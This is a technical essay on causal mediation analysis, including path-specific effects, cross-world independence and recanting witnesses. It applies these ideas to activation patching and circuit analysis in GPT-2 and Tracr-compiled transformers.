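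This causes trouble in a network built like a transformer. Let three components, f0, f1 and f2, run in that order. Each reads the input X and the outputs of all earlier components, and the output Y reads X and all three components. A path from X to Y can pass through any subset of the components, so there are eight paths. Suppose we want to select only these two:

- X → f0 → f1 → Y
- X → f1 → f2 → Y

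The paths X → f0 → f1 → Y and X → f1 → f2 → Y together use six edges. Those edges also form X → f1 → Y and X → f0 → f1 → f2 → Y, because either route into f1 can be followed by either route out. Removing any of the six edges would break one of the two paths we want, so no effect subgraph isolates the pair. As *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) points out, "active" and "blocked" describe whole paths, and every edge of a blocked path may also lie on some active path.

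Suppose every component and Y sum their inputs, and X changes from 0 to 1. Then f0 = 1, f1 = 2, f2 = 4 and Y = 8, with each of the eight paths contributing 1. The effect along the two selected paths should therefore be 2. In the modified model for the six edges, f1 receives 1 from X and 1 from f0, so f1 = 2. The only active input to f2 is f1, so f2 = 2 and Y = f1 + f2 = 4.

Subtracting the two unwanted paths gives the right answer here only because everything is linear. Suppose f1 squares its sum. The six edges now give f1 = 4, f2 = 4 and Y = 8. The effects along the wanted pair and the unwanted pair are still 2 each. The other 4 units are interaction between the two pairs and cannot be assigned to either one by subtraction.

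Pairs like this are normal in a large network. If we treat each attention layer and each MLP in GPT-2 small as one component, there are 24 components between the embedding and the output, connected by 325 edges that form 2²⁴ paths, or about 16.8 million. There are 2³²⁵ possible sets of edges and 2 to the power of 16.8 million possible sets of paths, so almost every set of paths shares its effect subgraph with other sets. This matters only when testing a claim about a particular set of paths. Many claims about a network concern edges, and the effect subgraph is enough for those.

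### Node, edge and path interventions

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) avoids this limit by assigning values to whole paths. It distinguishes three kinds of intervention, each including the previous one as a special case.

A node intervention is the ordinary do operation, with one value per variable.

An edge intervention can give a variable a different value for each edge that leaves it. For example, if smoking harms the heart only through nicotine, then someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes counts as a non-smoker for heart disease but as a smoker for smoking's other effects. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, represent such cases in a graph by giving the treatment a separate copy for each variable it affects directly. An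 ordinary node intervention on the copies is then equivalent to an edge intervention on the original treatment.

A path intervention can give a variable a different value for each path that starts from it. An edge intervention gives the same result if all the paths that share a first edge have the same value. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen give the example of an HIV study whose results were disappointing, perhaps because the drug worked badly or because patients did not take it reliably. The effect through adherence uses all the paths that start with an edge from a drug exposure to adherence, so an edge intervention can measure it.

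The selected pair in the three-component network requires a path intervention because X → f1 → f2 → Y should carry x and X → f1 → Y should carry x*, but both start with the edge X → f1. The two paths in the small network also share their first edge, X → A, so no edge intervention on X can separate them either. An effect subgraph can separate the small network's paths by blocking a later edge. Effect subgraphs can therefore express some path interventions that are not edge interventions on X, but not all of them.

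To calculate the result of a path intervention, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen work backwards from the outcome. To find what f1 should pass to Y, take the paths that end in f1 → Y, remove that last edge, and compute f1 from the values assigned to the shortened paths. Then do the same for whatever f1 reads. With x on the two selected paths and x* on the other six, this gives:

- **What f1 passes to Y:** f1(x*, f0(x)). The change reaches f1 through f0 and not directly from X.
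- **What f1 passes to f2:** f1(x, f0(x*)). The change reaches f1 directly from X and not through f0.
- **What f2 passes to Y:** f2(x*, f0(x*), f1(x, f0(x*))). The only changed input is the second version of f1.

X and f0 pass their reference values to Y. If every component sums its inputs, each version of f1 equals 1, f2 equals 1, and Y = 1 + 1 = 2, which is the intended answer.

Definition 8 cannot produce this result because it allows each variable only two values, the one in the modified model and the one under x*. Here f1 has to pass Y a value computed from one mixture of old and new inputs and pass f2 a value computed from a different mixture, and neither is its value under x*. f0 also has to pass two different values to f1, depending on where f1's output goes next, so a separate value for each edge would not be enough. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill,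 MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gets the same separation in neural networks by giving each path its own copy of the input.

A definition can start from a set of paths and still mix them with other paths. Malinsky and colleagues also define their effects for a chosen set of paths, but then sort each variable's parents by whether the connecting edge lies on any chosen path. For the pair above, this includes all six edges and gives 4, where Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's definition gives 2. The two definitions agree whenever all the paths that share a first edge have the same value, which is the case Malinsky and colleagues' main results cover. Outside that case, "the effect along these two paths" can refer to either definition's result.

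## Why these effects are hard to learn in people and computable in a network

Estimating an average total effect does not require observing any patient both with and without treatment. One group gets the drug, another does not, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average of Y(x) − Y(x*). The pure direct effect also requires Y(x, M(x*)), the outcome of a treated patient who takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated. A doctor can learn M(x*) for a patient only by leaving that patient untreated, and then cannot observe the patient's outcome under treatment. Y(x, M(x*)) is therefore a cross-world quantity, one that combines values a single unit would take under two incompatible settings of the cause. Randomisation lets one group stand in for another's missing outcomes, but as Naimi and colleagues point out, no group is ever in the combination of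 states that Y(x, M(x*)) requires.

The controlled direct effect avoids the problem, since an experimenter can estimate it by randomising both the drug and the aspirin dose.

### What a crossover trial leaves open

In a crossover trial, each patient spends one period on the treatment and another off it. If the first period has no effect on the second, the experimenter observes M(x), Y(x), M(x*) and Y(x*) for the same person. Robins and Greenland showed that even these four values do not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions when the experimenter randomises only the exposure.

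Four patients illustrate the reason. All of them take aspirin only when treated, but they differ in what they need to recover:

| Recovers with | Y(x*, M(x)): aspirin, no treatment | Y(x, M(x*)): treatment, no aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 1 | 0 |
| Treatment | 0 | 1 |
| Only both together | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 |

In the trial, each of these patients takes aspirin and recovers in the treated period, and does neither in the untreated period. Their records are therefore identical, even though the treatment's effect is entirely indirect for the first patient and entirely direct for the second. The trial never shows either column of the table, because the patients take aspirin whenever they are treated and never otherwise.

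Robins and Richardson describe an experiment, which they credit to Robins and Greenland, that would show the second column. Researchers would leave the patients untreated and record their aspirin use, then "return each subject to their pre-intervention state", treat them, and hold their aspirin at the recorded amount. Returning patients to their earlier state is usually impossible, especially when the outcome is death. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* allows for rare cases in which a valid crossover trial makes it feasible.

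### Pearl's independence condition

Pearl replaced the missing observation with an assumption. For every mediator level m,

Y(x, m) is independent of M(x*)

In the aspirin example, this means that knowing how well a patient would do under treatment with a set dose of aspirin would not help predict how much aspirin they would take untreated. This condition is called cross-world independence. It may hold only among patients who share certain background characteristics, such as age, in which case the analyst applies the formulas within each group and averages the results.

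The average of Y(x, M(x*)) is always

Σₘ E[Y(x, m) | M(x*) = m] · P(M(x*) = m)

The first factor is the cross-world part because it describes how people with a certain aspirin habit when untreated would fare under treatment. Under the condition, that habit is irrelevant and the factor becomes E[Y(x, m)]. An experiment that randomises both treatment and aspirin can then estimate the first factor, and one that randomises only treatment can estimate the second.

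Sometimes no experiment is necessary. Pearl's condition always holds in what he calls Markovian models, which have no cycles and whose noise terms are independent of one another. If, in addition, nothing confounds the effect of X on M, ordinary conditional averages can replace the experimental ones. This gives his equations 17 and 27:

Pure direct effect = Σₘ [E(Y | x, m) − E(Y | x*, m)] · P(m | x*)

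Pure indirect effect = Σₘ E(Y | x*, m) · [P(m | x) − P(m | x*)]

The natural direct effect is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each mediator level is without the treatment. The natural indirect effect is how much the overall recovery rate would change if each mediator level became as common as it is with the treatment, while the recovery rate at each level stayed as it is without the treatment.

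Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of untreated patients take aspirin and 80% of treated patients do, and that these are the recovery rates:

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 20% | 30% |
| Treated | 40% | 70% |

The treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points without aspirin and by 40 with it. Weighting these by 70% and 30%, the shares of untreated patients who don't and do take aspirin, gives a pure direct effect of 14 + 12 = 26 points. Aspirin adds 10 points for untreated patients, and treatment raises its use by 50 points, so the pure indirect effect is 5 points. Recovery rises from 23% to 64%, a total effect of 41 points, and the remaining 10 are mediated interaction.

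The figure of 26 depends heavily on the independence condition. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* gives the exact bounds that hold without it when M and Y are binary. In the example, 70% of patients would take no aspirin if untreated, and 40% would recover if treated without aspirin. Between 10% and 40% of all patients could be in both groups. Another 30% would take aspirin if untreated, and 70% would recover if treated with aspirin, so between 0% and 30% could be in both of those groups. The average of Y(x, M(x*)) is the sum of the two overlaps, which lies between 10% and 70%. Subtracting the untreated recovery rate of 23% puts the pure direct effect between −13 and 47 percentage points, so without the condition these data do not establish even its sign.

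### An assumption that no experiment can check

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* also describes a hypothetical study in which the condition fails unnoticed. Researchers run a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, in a poor district where shops already sell it. Let X be whether a person is in the trial, M whether they take ivermectin, and Y whether their sight is poor nine months later. The drug sometimes causes an immune reaction that damages the eye, so the researchers open a clinic to treat the reaction in trial participants only.

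Some people are more willing than others to use medical care. Outside the trial, this willingness affects who buys ivermectin but does not affect sight in any other way, because there is no clinic to visit. Inside the trial, it affects who uses the clinic but not who takes ivermectin, because the researchers assign the drug at random. It does not confound the mediator with the outcome in either setting.

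But Pearl's condition requires M(x*), ivermectin use outside the trial, to be independent of Y(x, m), sight inside it. Readiness influences both, so the condition fails and equation 17 gives the wrong answer. An analyst who knew only about X, M and Y would not detect the error by randomising both trial membership and ivermectin, because the results would match the existing data perfectly.

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe another practical case in which the assumption fails even though no consequence of the treatment confounds the mediator and the outcome. They consider the assumption hard to verify or to justify from background knowledge, and discuss bounds as an alternative. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), no physical experiment can ensure that the assumption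 holds. Steen and Vansteelandt describe the field as roughly divided between sceptics and advocates of such assumptions.

According to Robins and Richardson, the strictest sceptics hold that a theory is not scientific if it assigns a definite value to the pure direct effect but no experiment on the model's variables could refute that value. They explain that many philosophers of science do not accept so sharp a line, because experiments that could test other causal claims are often unethical or infeasible. Even a feasible test depends on the assumptions that its participants resemble the population of interest and that the intervention changes only what it is meant to change. These are good reasons not to dismiss the pure direct effect outright, but they are not reasons to believe that the independence condition holds in a particular study. The ivermectin example suggests that an analyst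 needs to know how the data arose, including facts about variables outside the model.

### The recanting witness theorem

Independent noise terms are enough to identify the pure direct and indirect effects in Pearl's simple graphs, but not every path-specific effect. In 2001 Pearl noted that the effect along X → Z → W → Y in his example cannot be identified even with independent noise terms, and he left readers to work out which effects can be. Avin and colleagues solved the problem in 2005. They call a quantity identifiable from experiments if the results of all possible experiments on the model's variables determine its value.

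Their criterion uses the recanting witness, which they define as a variable R, other than the cause X, for which the graph contains:

- an active path from X to R
- an active path from R to Y
- a blocked path from R to Y

By the theorem, a path-specific effect is not identifiable from experiments if there is a recanting witness, but it is identifiable in every Markovian model if there is none.

The second half follows from the rules for moving blocks. If there is no witness, the rules move every block to an edge that leaves X. Every other variable then needs only one value, and because the noise terms are independent, the probability of the outcome splits into factors that can be measured in separate experiments. In the AZT example, measuring the effect with painkiller use kept at its untreated level requires one experiment that withholds AZT and records headaches, and another that gives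 AZT and sets headaches to each level.

The corresponding effect for antibiotics has pneumonia as its witness. It depends on how many patients would get pneumonia both with and without AZT, how many only with it, and so on. Experiments on separate groups cannot determine these numbers. The effect is also the pure direct effect when antibiotics are treated as the only mediator, so even a pure direct effect can be unidentifiable. Equation 17 does not apply because pneumonia, which AZT can cause, influences both antibiotic use and survival.

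Avin and colleagues proved the first half with two models that agree on every experiment. In both, X affects R, R affects V and Y, and V affects Y. A noise term divides the population into three equally common types, and the models differ only in how R responds to X in each type:

| Type | Model 1: R(x*) | Model 1: R(x) | Model 2: R(x*) | Model 2: R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
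| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

V simply copies R. Y is 1 if R is 1, V is 1 or a fair coin lands on 1.

In both models, R is 1 in two thirds of the population under x* and in one third under x. An experiment that sets R to a fixed value overrides the only equation that differs between the models, so it cannot distinguish them either.

Suppose we now activate only the path X → R → V → Y and block the edge R → Y. V receives R(x), while Y receives R(x*) directly. Y is 1 if R(x), R(x*) or the coin is 1. In model 1, every type has a 1 in at least one of its two columns, so the probability that Y = 1 is 1. In model 2, Y is always 1 for types 1 and 2 but depends on the coin for type 3, so the probability is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

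Robins and Richardson consider two further assumptions that would determine the answer. The first is that R(x) and R(x*) are independent. In this example, both would then be 0 in 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of the population, and the probability that Y = 1 would be 8/9. The second is that R(x) is a fixed function of R(x*). The only function that fits the experiments turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which makes the probability 1. The data are compatible with both assumptions, and Robins and Richardson advise against adopting either just to obtain an estimate. Avin and colleagues note that the effects are identifiable in linear models, even with a witness.

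Naimi and colleagues use "recanting witness" in a second sense, applying it to the exposure itself because the exposure takes one value along the direct path and another along the indirect one. In that sense every pure direct or indirect effect has a recanting witness, whereas the 2005 definition doesn't allow the cause to be one.

### Splitting the treatment

Pearl defended the pure direct effect with examples where it matters in practice, such as a drug redesigned to cause no headaches. Robins and Richardson noticed that such examples describe an ordinary intervention on part of the treatment, and worked through one about cigarettes.

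Let X be smoking, M high blood pressure and Y a heart attack. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in a cigarette affects blood pressure. Split X into N, exposure to nicotine, and O, exposure to everything else. Current smokers have both and non-smokers have neither. Someone who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would have O without N. They would have a non-smoker's blood pressure but the rest of a smoker's exposure, so their outcome would be Y(x, M(x*)). Once such cigarettes exist, a trial can measure this quantity directly.

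Researchers can also estimate it beforehand. Blood pressure depends only on N, so its distribution can come from non-smokers. At a given blood pressure, the risk of a heart attack depends only on O, so that risk can come from smokers. If nothing confounds blood pressure and heart attacks, the estimate is

Σₘ E(Y | x, m) · P(m | x*)

which is also what Pearl's condition gives. The difference is that a trial with all four combinations of N and O could now prove the assumptions wrong. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* calls effects separable when data from the two existing combinations are enough to predict the other two. The same approach would expose the error in the ivermectin study, where the researchers could open the clinic to people outside the trial and see what happened to their sight.

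Splitting requires parts that someone can separate. Robins and Richardson imagine that nicotine itself acts on the same type of receptor in two places: the neck, where it raises blood pressure, and the arteries of the heart. They also suppose that the body makes its own nicotine. To block only the route through the neck, a microscopic cage around the cells there would have to keep out nicotine from cigarettes while letting in the body's identical nicotine. They suggest that chemists might one day tag the nicotine in cigarettes so that a cage could catch it, but accept that some readers will find this far-fetched.

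A recanting witness also prevents a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes from measuring the pure direct effect. Suppose N and O both affect some variable L, which in turn affects blood pressure and heart attacks. The trial would still measure a real effect, but L would take a value produced by O without N, and that value need not be L(x) or L(x*).

### Running the same prompt both ways

The experiment that Robins and Richardson considered impossible is routine in a transformer. A noising run computes Y(x, M(x*)) directly. The run on x* supplies the component's output without changing the model, so the run on x still starts from the pre-intervention state.

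Identification problems arise when different models fit the same evidence. An experimenter who sees only groups of people cannot distinguish Avin and colleagues' two models, but anyone who could read the equation for R and the value of its noise term would know which row of the table applied to each person. A researcher with a network's weights has this kind of access. The small network from earlier has a recanting witness, since the effect along the path X → A → M → Y requires A = 1 in the equation for M and A = 0 in the equation for Y. Substituting those values gave an effect of 2, with no assumption about independence. This calculation requires access to the network's internals, because someone who can only send prompts and read replies cannot insert M(x*).

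Pearl's condition still matters if a researcher averages over prompt pairs before combining M(x*) with Y(x, m). For one pair, both are constants, so they are independent. Across many pairs they vary, often together. Suppose that in half the pairs M(x*) = 1 and Y(x, m) = m, while in the other half M(x*) = 0 and Y(x, m) = 0. Patching each pair and then averaging gives the correct answer, 1/2. Combining the separate averages as in Pearl's formula gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because the average of Y(x, 1) is 1/2 and M(x*) is 1 in half the pairs.

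Patching also resembles splitting the treatment. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* warns that separate copies of a treatment, one for each edge, may have no counterpart in reality. But in a network, a program can give one head the clean embedding and another the corrupted one, and can do the same with any intermediate value. The code determines which components receive each copy, so researchers don't have to assume, as they do with nicotine, that a copy has no side effects.

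### Recanting witnesses in the residual stream

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that the residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every mediator in a transformer. They take this as a reason to suspect that patching does not isolate a component's own contribution.

The claim about the graph is right with one exception. Selecting only the paths through one head requires the stream entering its layer to pass its clean value to that head and its corrupted value around it, which makes the stream a recanting witness under the 2005 definition. The same is true of the stream just before an MLP. The exception is a head in the first layer when the researcher treats the embedding as the cause, because the definition excludes the cause.

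The theorem is about what experiments can establish when the equations are unknown, so it does not imply that the effect is unidentifiable in a network, where the equations are known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that a denoising run returns exactly the path-specific effect with the bypass blocked. In a population of patients, a recanting witness would make that same effect unidentifiable.

They are right, however, that interaction stops the pure effects from adding up to the total. This is a separate problem that can occur with or without a witness:

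| | Pure effects add up to the total | Pure effects do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| No recanting witness | M = X, Y = X + M | M = X, Y = X·M (Pearl's aspirin patient) |
| Recanting witness (A) | A = X, M = 2A, Y = A + M | A = X, M = 2A, Y = A + M + A·M |

The right-hand column differs from the left only in having a product. In a transformer, the residual stream provides a bypass, but an interaction also requires later layers to do more than add the bypass and the component's output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero when those layers only add the two effects. They also tested 129 transformers that a compiler had built from short programs and found no interaction in most of them, even though these transformers have residual streams.

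Because the problem is interaction, the patching score is correct for the effect it measures. The score would be in doubt if the effect were unidentifiable. The researcher can also calculate the interaction, since all four outputs in its formula come from runs of the same model.

### What still depends on the sample of prompts

With full access to a network, researchers can compute the effect for one pair of prompts, but claims about a task cover many pairs that nobody has run. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs to study the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average (95% confidence interval ±0.15). Each measurement was exact, so the interval reflects only the random sampling of pairs.

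More pairs would narrow the interval, but only for the kind of sentence and corruption that the researchers chose. Effects on sentences with a different structure could differ by much more than 0.15, just as a drug tested in young adults may work quite differently in the elderly. The choice of prompts defines the population, and running more computation on those prompts can't show that they represent the task people have in mind.

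Searching for a circuit, the set of components that together carry out a task, adds another source of variation. A head that narrowly qualifies for the circuit on one sample of prompts may not qualify on the next, so the reported circuit can change even though the network has not. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats interpretability as an estimation problem and analyses its variance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite it as evidence that circuit evaluations vary widely with the prompt distribution, the subsample of data and the method of replacing activations.

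## Patching components: which indirect effect, and what interactions do to it

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated parts of a language model as mediators to find which ones produce gender stereotypes. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. They measured bias by dividing the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun by that of the stereotypical one, which here gives 3.1/22.4, or 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio to 13.1. Their total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

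The reference prompt x* is the sentence about the nurse, and x is the sentence about the man. For the direct effect, they ran the model on "man" while keeping a component at its value for "nurse". For the indirect effect, they ran it on "nurse" and gave the component its value for "man". These are Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects (also called the pure direct and pure indirect effects), each divided by the ratio on the reference prompt. Dividing every effect for a prompt by the same number does not change whether the effects add up.

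They studied neurons with 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions, patching the neurons at the position of the profession. For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They replaced a head's attention weights, which set how much it reads from each earlier position, rather than its whole output. In GPT-2 small, ten heads were enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144, and about 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

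The direct and indirect effects of the heads nearly added up to the total effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in such a nonlinear model. For a single head this is weak evidence, because a head that does almost nothing has an indirect effect near zero and a direct effect near the total, so the two add up to roughly the total in any model. Their intervention on all heads at once is a better test. In every GPT-2 model except the smallest, the joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect, and their sum was still close to the total.

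The sum is exact if the total indirect effect equals the pure one. Across all heads and sentences, the best-fitting line relating the two effects had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0. It explained 78% of the variance, so the effects were close on average but could differ for a particular head and sentence.

The indirect effects of individual neurons in GPT-2 small were far from additive. They summed to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Measuring bias as a ratio may explain part of this gap. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. Two neurons that each multiply the ratio by 10 have effects of 9 each, or 18 in total, but patching both multiplies it by 100, which is an effect of 99.

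### Restoring a component and removing it

As in the small network, the two directions of activation patching compute different indirect effects when the corrupted prompt is the reference:

- **Denoising:** Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*), the pure indirect effect.
- **Noising:** Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*)), the total indirect effect.

Two small networks show how much these indirect effects can differ. Let H1 and H2 be heads that output 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. If the network's output is Y = max(H1, H2), the heads are redundant, since either one is enough to make Y equal 1. If Y = min(H1, H2), both heads must output 1 for Y to equal 1.

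| | Y = max(H1, H2) | Y = min(H1, H2) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with clean H1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean run with corrupted H1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect of H1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total indirect effect of H1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mediated interaction | −1 | 1 |

Denoising one of two redundant heads restores the entire output, while noising it has no effect because the other head is still there. If the heads only work together, denoising one has no effect, while noising it removes the entire output. H1 and H2 have the same scores, so when they are redundant, their pure effects sum to 2 and their total effects sum to 0, although the output changes by 1.

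Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as OR and AND gates. They treat denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. When components run in sequence, one that passes the sufficiency test may still depend on earlier ones. In their hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's saved output reflects clean versions of everything before it, so restoring that output restores the answer, even though the neuron could not have produced the answer without the head.

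Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects the redundant case to an old problem in philosophy. If two rocks hit a bottle at once and either alone would have broken it, a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. A milder version occurs when two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum. Mueller recommends patching in both directions, but notes that nobody had yet shown strict redundancy in a large language model. Contributions in these models more often add up at least partly, so each component has some measurable effect.

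Patching a component in both directions can still miss its contribution to the output. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three heads are 1, and all three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring one head in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, because only one head is 1. Removing one from the clean run leaves the output at 1, because the other two are still 1. Each head's pure indirect effect, total indirect effect and mediated interaction are therefore all 0. A head affects the output only when the other two differ, which happens in neither run.

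### What determines the size of the interaction

Both indirect effects come from moving the component from its corrupted to its clean value, with the bypass corrupted for the pure effect and clean for the total one. The two can differ only if moving the bypass changes how strongly the output responds to the component, which is a matter of second derivatives. Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn this into an exact formula:

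Mediated interaction = δ_Mᵀ Q δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in what the bypass carries. Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the final output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the small network with Y = A + M + A·M, M changes by 2, A changes by 1 and the mixed second derivative is 1, so the formula gives 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, as before. The formula requires smooth functions, so it doesn't apply to max and min, but it does apply to the operations in models like GPT-2.

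The interaction therefore cannot exceed the size of δ_M times the size of δ_B times the largest curvature in the region. If a more similar pair of prompts halves both changes and leaves the curvature unchanged, the interaction falls to a quarter, while the pure effect falls only to about half. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain the near-additivity that Vig and colleagues found, since changing "she" to "he" is a small edit.

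To see how much the interaction matters in practice, they ranked all of a model's attention heads by each effect and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means both directions of patching put the heads in the same order.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
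| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, first year changed | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, first year changed | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model has to continue a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, and the corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01. Tasks differ in much more than how similar their prompts are, so the two corruptions of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small are a fairer comparison. The correlation there falls from 0.919 to 0.509 when the corrupted names are unrelated. A correlation over all heads also gives full weight to heads with effects close to zero, whose order may mean little. But the most important heads change places too, as the next part shows.

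Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the patched value of six heads gradually from clean to corrupted. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts when the bypass stays the same and the curvature is roughly constant.

The 129 transformers tested were each compiled from a short program by a tool called Tracr. Researchers use these models to test methods for finding circuits because the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of the 129, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so an interaction can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changes, for example when it compares two counts. A method that handles interactions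 badly could therefore do well on these benchmarks and fail on GPT-2.

### The heads of the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues had identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small that work together on the indirect-object task. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, use this to steer the later name movers away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name movers push against the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for each of these heads on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. L9H9 stands for head 9 in layer 9:

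| Head | Role | Pure effect (denoising) | Total effect (noising) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads. Inserting its output from the clean prompt into a run that otherwise contains no trace of the right name moves the logit difference by 2.575. Removing that output from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model compensates for most of the loss. The two effects of L9H6 have opposite signs, so judging by noising alone, L9H6 would seem to harm the task, although it copies the right name.

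Denoising misses the heads that detect repetition. These heads pass on information about which name occurs twice. Inserting that information into a corrupted run may affect which name the later heads copy, but the corrupted prompt contains only three unrelated names, and the score compares only "Mary" and "John".

Choosing the top 26 heads by either effect would lose part of the circuit. Under noising, L9H9 ranks twelfth, and the four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 15 and 128, compared with between 4 and 12 under denoising. Denoising leaves out eight of the nine heads that help detect repetition, all of which noising includes. These rankings use averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than the average effect.

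### Patching several components at once

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then keep or remove a whole set. Let Y(∅) be the output of the clean run and Y(C) the output after noising every component in a set C. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(∅) − Y(C) = sum of the total indirect effects in C + sum of the cross-interactions in C

where every subset of two or more components has its own cross-interaction. For a pair it is

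Cross-interaction of A and B = Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅)

which is what removing both costs beyond the sum of their separate costs. For the two redundant heads, the cost of removing both is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. For the two heads that only work together, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The cross-interactions have the opposite sign to the mediated interactions in the earlier table because they measure how a head's effect changes when the other head goes from clean to corrupted, not from corrupted to clean. The three voting heads, which had zeros everywhere, now show up. Each of the three pairs has a cross-interaction of 1 and the triple has one of −2, so removing all three costs 0 + 3 − 2 = 1.

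A cross-interaction can be negative even in a linear network. Without its product, the small network is A = X, M = 2A and Y = A + M. Removing A also sets M to zero and lowers Y by 3, removing M lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 3. The cross-interaction is 3 − (3 + 2) = −2 because the separate scores for A and M both count the route that runs through A and then M. The mediated interaction of M is zero in the same network. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps to detect repetition have negative cross-interactions, as one would expect if the S-inhibition heads read the output of the other heads.

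For the full circuit, the total indirect effects of the 26 heads sum to about 5.66, but removing all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. Fully explaining the gap would require a cross-interaction for each of about 67 million subsets of the heads.

Removing all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, which is less than removing these 26 does, and the drop was smaller on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Only attention heads move information between positions, and the two prompts in a pair end with the same word. Replacing every head's output at every position therefore makes the final position identical to that of the corrupted run, where the prompt gives no reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". So 3.68 is the total effect of changing the prompt. Removing only the circuit leaves the other 118 heads in place, and they push the output past this neutral point towards the wrong name.

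Vaidyanathan and colleagues quantify this by treating the circuit and the other heads as two components:

3.68 ≈ 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52

Removing the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also removed, so they harm. The cross-interaction of −2.52 is the difference between these two changes. The 1.44 drop also measures the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. A faithfulness score is therefore also a noising effect, with the rest of the model as the mediator.

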